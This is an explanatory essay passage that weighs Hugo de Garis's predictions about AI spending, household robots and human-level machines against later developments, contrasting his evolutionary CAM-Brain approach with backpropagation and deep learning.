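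In *The Artilect War*, de Garis also predicted that within a decade the United States and China would each, or between them, spend billions of dollars a year on brain building for robot soldiers, tanks and unmanned aircraft. The White House put all unclassified federal research on AI at about $1.1 billion for 2015, four years after the due date, and brain-like machines were a small part of that. The Pentagon did fund some brain building through SyNAPSE, a programme that its research agency, DARPA, started in 2008 to develop electronics modelled on the brain. SyNAPSE helped pay for IBM's 2009 brain simulation and for TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons that IBM presented in 2014. By then IBM had received more than $50 million from the programme. Secret programmes could have raised the totals, so the forecast is hard to settle, but publicly known spending fell well short of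 billions a year.

### Wrong, or right but late?

On a strict reading, the industry forecasts were wrong. Nobody sells brains assembled from evolved modules, and the modules never got much beyond small, separate tasks. The 1995 forecast also fails if the industry is defined by its product instead of its method, because de Garis named the intelligent robot as the product, and the robot industry is still small compared with oil or cars.

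De Garis's own text partly supports a more generous reading. In *The Artilect War* he predicted that "AI based products" in general would underlie the world economy. His first example was computers that people would talk to, and he thought some owners would come to prefer these conversations to those with other people. He also described teaching machines that would search the world's stores of knowledge for a student. Chatbots now do both jobs, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Read this way, de Garis correctly foresaw a huge demand for machine intelligence but expected it too soon and in the wrong form. People mostly use it through the phones and computers they already own, and the company that runs the service can replace the model without selling them a new machine.

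How much credit he deserves depends on how hard this was to foresee. He argued that nearly everyone would want a useful household robot at an affordable price, which few people would have disputed. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar case in his 2007 article "A Robot in Every Home". Predicting when and how anyone could supply such robots was much harder, and de Garis was wrong about both.

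His claim about the industry's size was bolder. In 1995 commercial AI was a minor business, a few years after the market for expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) had collapsed, yet he predicted that its successor would rank with the oil industry. He based this on an analogy with the growth of rocketry, without estimating how many people would buy an artificial brain or what they would pay. AI's later growth supports his optimism more than his reasoning about the market.

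## Human-level machines, and the different route taken by deep learning

De Garis was much more cautious about human-level machines than about household robots. He never gave a firm date for them, but he did name a time when he thought they would still not exist, and he described what engineers would need before they could build them.

### The earliest dates he allowed

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis used the term "climbing time" for the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the point when their intelligence grows explosively. He thought this period would not begin before 2030, about ten years after the arrival of molecular engineering. Machines would then take at least another ten years, and probably many more, to reach human level, so they would not do so before about 2040. Elsewhere in the book he doubted that human-level machines would arrive within 50 years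 (by about 2051), but added "who knows".

Both statements set a lower limit on when human-level machines would arrive, so an early arrival could refute them but a delay could not. De Garis expected artilects, machines vastly superior to humans, to come later. He thought people would be able to build them before 2100, though not in the 30 to 40 years he still expected to live.

De Garis expected slow progress because the brain is complex. Evolution had built it piece by piece over a very long time, and he thought neuroscientists would have to decipher the pieces one by one, with engineers copying each as it became clear. He acknowledged that his timetable assumed designs based on neuroscience that nobody had yet discovered. His prediction of a war also depended on slow progress, since people would have no time to form opposing camps if the rise in machine intelligence took less than about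 five years. A reader raised this objection, and de Garis wrote that it had made him think more than any other.

His statements about the nearer future are hard to reconcile. He expected millions of people to own talking robots within about a decade, yet he told the same reader that real achievements in artificial brains would not begin for at least 50 years.

### Ten thousand trillion signals a second

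In a 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimated how fast the brain processes information. He took 100 billion neurons, each connected to about 10,000 others, with each connection carrying at most ten one-bit signals a second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second

The result is reasonable as a rough figure. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated that this probably takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second. The range is wide because most neurons fire well below their maximum rate, but reproducing the effects of a single signal may take more than one operation.

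De Garis noted that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to his figure and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". He concluded that what was missing was knowledge of how the brain's circuits work. He therefore did not treat computing power as sufficient for intelligence, although some colleagues had accused him of doing so.

Hardware has since become far cheaper. One Nvidia B200 chip, announced in 2024, performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second on four-bit numbers. At de Garis's rate, a brain would process about 10²⁵ signals in 30 years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its 2023 language model. The comparison is loose, because a signal between neurons is not the same as an arithmetic operation. Still, ordinary silicon chips reached the scale of his estimate without the exotic hardware he expected.

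### The technologies he was waiting for

De Garis meant that exotic hardware mainly for artilects. He imagined a hand-held object of 10²⁴ atoms, each storing one bit and switching in a femtosecond (a quadrillionth of a second). He put its speed at roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second (these figures actually give 10³⁹), or 10²⁴ times the brain's speed.

Such a machine would have a severe heat problem. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing 10⁴⁰ bits a second would therefore release 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times humanity's total power use. An ordinary logic gate erases information because it takes in two bits and puts out one, so the output doesn't always determine the inputs. De Garis's solution was reversible computing, which uses gates with as many outputs as inputs. The computer calculates an answer,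 copies it, and then runs backwards to its starting state, erasing almost nothing.

He called this computing "heatless", but only an ideal machine would produce no heat. Real circuits also lose energy through electrical resistance, and reversible designs generally reduce that loss by running more slowly. Two of his conditions, no heat and femtosecond switching, therefore conflict.

| Technology | His expectation | In the laboratory | In products |
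|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per atom | About 2020 | In 2016 a Delft team stored about 8,000 bits in the positions of missing chlorine atoms; in 2017 IBM stored one bit in a single holmium atom | None; a hard disk used about 100,000 atoms per bit in 2017 |
| Reversible computing | Necessary for atomic-scale circuits | Test chips that recover part of their energy | Apparently none on general sale |
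| Quantum computing | Practical "soon" (2008), using a noise-resistant "topological" design | In 2024 Google reduced errors by spreading one unit of quantum information over more components; physicists dispute Microsoft's 2025 evidence for a topological chip | Machines for sale or rent, mostly for research; leading AI models run on ordinary chips |
| Molecular tools for studying the brain | Molecular engineering by about 2020–2030 | No molecular robots; electron microscopes produced a wiring map of a whole fruit-fly brain in 2024 and of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 2025 | No scanner can map every synapse in a living person |
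| Evolutionary engineering | The method for building artilects | Active research | Used to improve programs and designs, but rarely to train large networks from scratch |

De Garis expected new tools to explain the brain and engineers then to build intelligent machines from that explanation. Instead, deep learning came first, and neuroscientists used it to map the brain by tracing neurons through millions of microscope images. Hubel and Wiesel's earlier discoveries about the cat's visual cortex had helped inspire the layered networks that later recognised photographs, but the engineers who built those networks did not need a theory of how the whole brain works.

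### One score, or a direction for every weight

In 2008 de Garis still expected engineers to build artilects by evolution. He was right that nobody would set a brain's quadrillion connections by hand. But a genetic algorithm is only one way to avoid that, and it gets very little information from each trial.

In the model of the CAM-Brain Machine that de Garis and Korkin describe, 91,008 bits specified a module, with six for each of its 13,824 cells and seven more for each of its 1,152 possible neurons. De Garis and colleagues planned to test up to 60,000 candidates in a run. Each test produced a single score for how well the output matched the target, and there was no way to tell from that score which bits had helped.

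Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. For example, a network might have one input and two weights in a row. If the input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 1, the output is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the wanted output is 3, the error is the square of the difference, which is 4.

The calculation starts at the output, where a very small increase reduces the error by four times as much. The signal reaching the second weight is 1, so raising that weight raises the output by the same amount, giving a slope of −4. The input is 2, so raising the first weight raises the output by twice as much, giving a slope of −8. Both weights should therefore go up. With a step of 0.05 times the size of the slope, the first rises by 0.4 and the second by 0.2.

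A random mutation might instead raise the first weight by 0.4 and lower the second by 0.2:

| Change | First weight | Second weight | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Backpropagation step | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.16 | 0.71 |
| Random mutation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 2.43 |
| First half of the mutation only | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.80 | 1.44 |

The mutation lowers the error from 4 to 2.43, so the genetic algorithm would probably keep it. But half of the mutation, the change to the second weight, increased the error, and the algorithm can detect this only through further trials.

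A genetic algorithm's disadvantage against backpropagation grows with the size of the network. A small random change to the weights is as likely to do harm as good, and its typical effect, compared with an equally large change in the best direction, shrinks with the square root of the number of weights. In a network with a million weights, it is about a thousandth as large. Backpropagation finds the best direction for all million weights with roughly as much computation as two extra runs of the network. A genetic algorithm does somewhat better than single random steps because it combines the best of many candidates, but it has no direct way to work out how much each weight contributed to the result.

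De Garis could not simply have switched from evolution to backpropagation on the CBM, because backpropagation needs an error that changes smoothly with the weights. The machine's signals were either on or off, and its growth instructions either placed a connection or did not. Evolution also suited his early work on walking, where he could measure how far the legs had gone but did not know the right output at each moment. Many later modules had a target for every moment, which backpropagation uses well.

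The CBM also needed a person to choose a goal for each module, whereas a deep network learns as a whole. The network's designers choose the overall structure and one measure of error, and the training data determine what the internal parts do. A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of text, so ordinary writing supplies trillions of targets and nobody has to define 64,000 separate tasks. A finished CBM circuit did not normally go on learning. Most language models also keep their weights fixed once in use, although they can draw on new information in the text a user gives them.

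### From AlexNet to language models

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation in 1986, before de Garis started his work on artificial brains, and by the 1990s banks were using networks trained this way to read cheques. Larger networks needed more data and faster chips than were available at the time.

Both were available in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The network had about 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In a contest to name the objects in photographs, the right answer was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had less than 1% as many neurons as the CBM could store, but they had been trained together to do one difficult task.

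In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network in which each word of a text can draw directly on any other word the model is allowed to see. It processes many words at once during training, which makes good use of modern chips. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as the model, its data and its computing power grow. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion weights. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made a later version available to the public. Developers have since added training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

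De Garis anticipated part of this in 2001. He imagined plotting people's intelligence against features of their brains, such as the number of connections per neuron, and then building machines with more of those features to extend the trend. OpenAI's researchers extended a similar curve, but they measured artificial networks and did not need to know what made Einstein's brain unusual. De Garis does not appear to have published a detailed assessment of deep learning or language models.

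### How close to human level?

The best AI systems of late 2026 can finish many jobs that people do on a computer for pay. One test of this is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a very fast rise for 13 months, but the model still fell short on more than half of the projects.

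In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

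Epoch's results seem close to human level if judged by the average of 82%, but far from it if judged by the pass rate of zero. The comparison also depends on which people are chosen, since an agent may match a freelancer on one project and fall short of a specialist on another. Neither test covers physical work, so a model could pass both and still be unable to clean a kitchen, one of the jobs de Garis expected household robots to do.

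De Garis never specified a test for "human level". Sometimes he meant a rate of processing, which a single chip now roughly matches, and sometimes the full range of human abilities, which no machine has. His lower limits of 2040 and 2051 therefore still hold under the second definition, though they look much less certain than they did in 2001. His forecast that no "interestingly" intelligent machines would appear before 2030 has fared worse, since chatbots that could write programs and explain scientific papers were in wide use by 2023. He was too optimistic about talking household robots, which he had expected to come first.

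### Where evolution is still useful

Researchers still use evolutionary methods. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu and colleagues used one to adjust language models with billions of weights. They made 30 copies of a model, added different random noise to all the weights of each, and scored the copies on a task. They then shifted the original model's weights towards the noise that produced higher scores, and repeated the process. On an arithmetic puzzle, this worked better than the standard trial-and-error training methods they compared it with.

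The result is surprising because random changes usually achieve little in a large network. A likely explanation is that the models had already learned a lot through backpropagation, so many different small changes could improve them. De Garis wanted evolution to create a network's abilities from nothing, which is much harder.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, applies evolution to computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Google also uses a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve that recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. These results support de Garis's view that repeated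 variation and selection can produce useful designs that people had missed. But AlphaEvolve's changes are informed by what a network learned through backpropagation, whereas the CBM flipped bits at random.

The closest modern relative of his growing networks is the neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a small neural network replaces the hand-written rule. In *BraiNCA*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026) trained a 256-cell automaton to form a smiley face from a random start in 35 steps. Each cell had to become background, outline or facial feature without knowing its position in the grid. A run counted as successful if at least 98% of the cells were right. Versions with a few long-distance connections, which spared information from having to pass from neighbour to neighbour, learned faster.

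Forming a face on a small grid is far simpler than building a brain, but it resembles what de Garis called "artificial embryology", in which cells following local instructions grow into a useful structure. He wrote his automaton's rules by hand and used evolution to find the growth instructions. Pio-Lopez and colleagues instead had their system learn its rule, using backpropagation for the smiley face.
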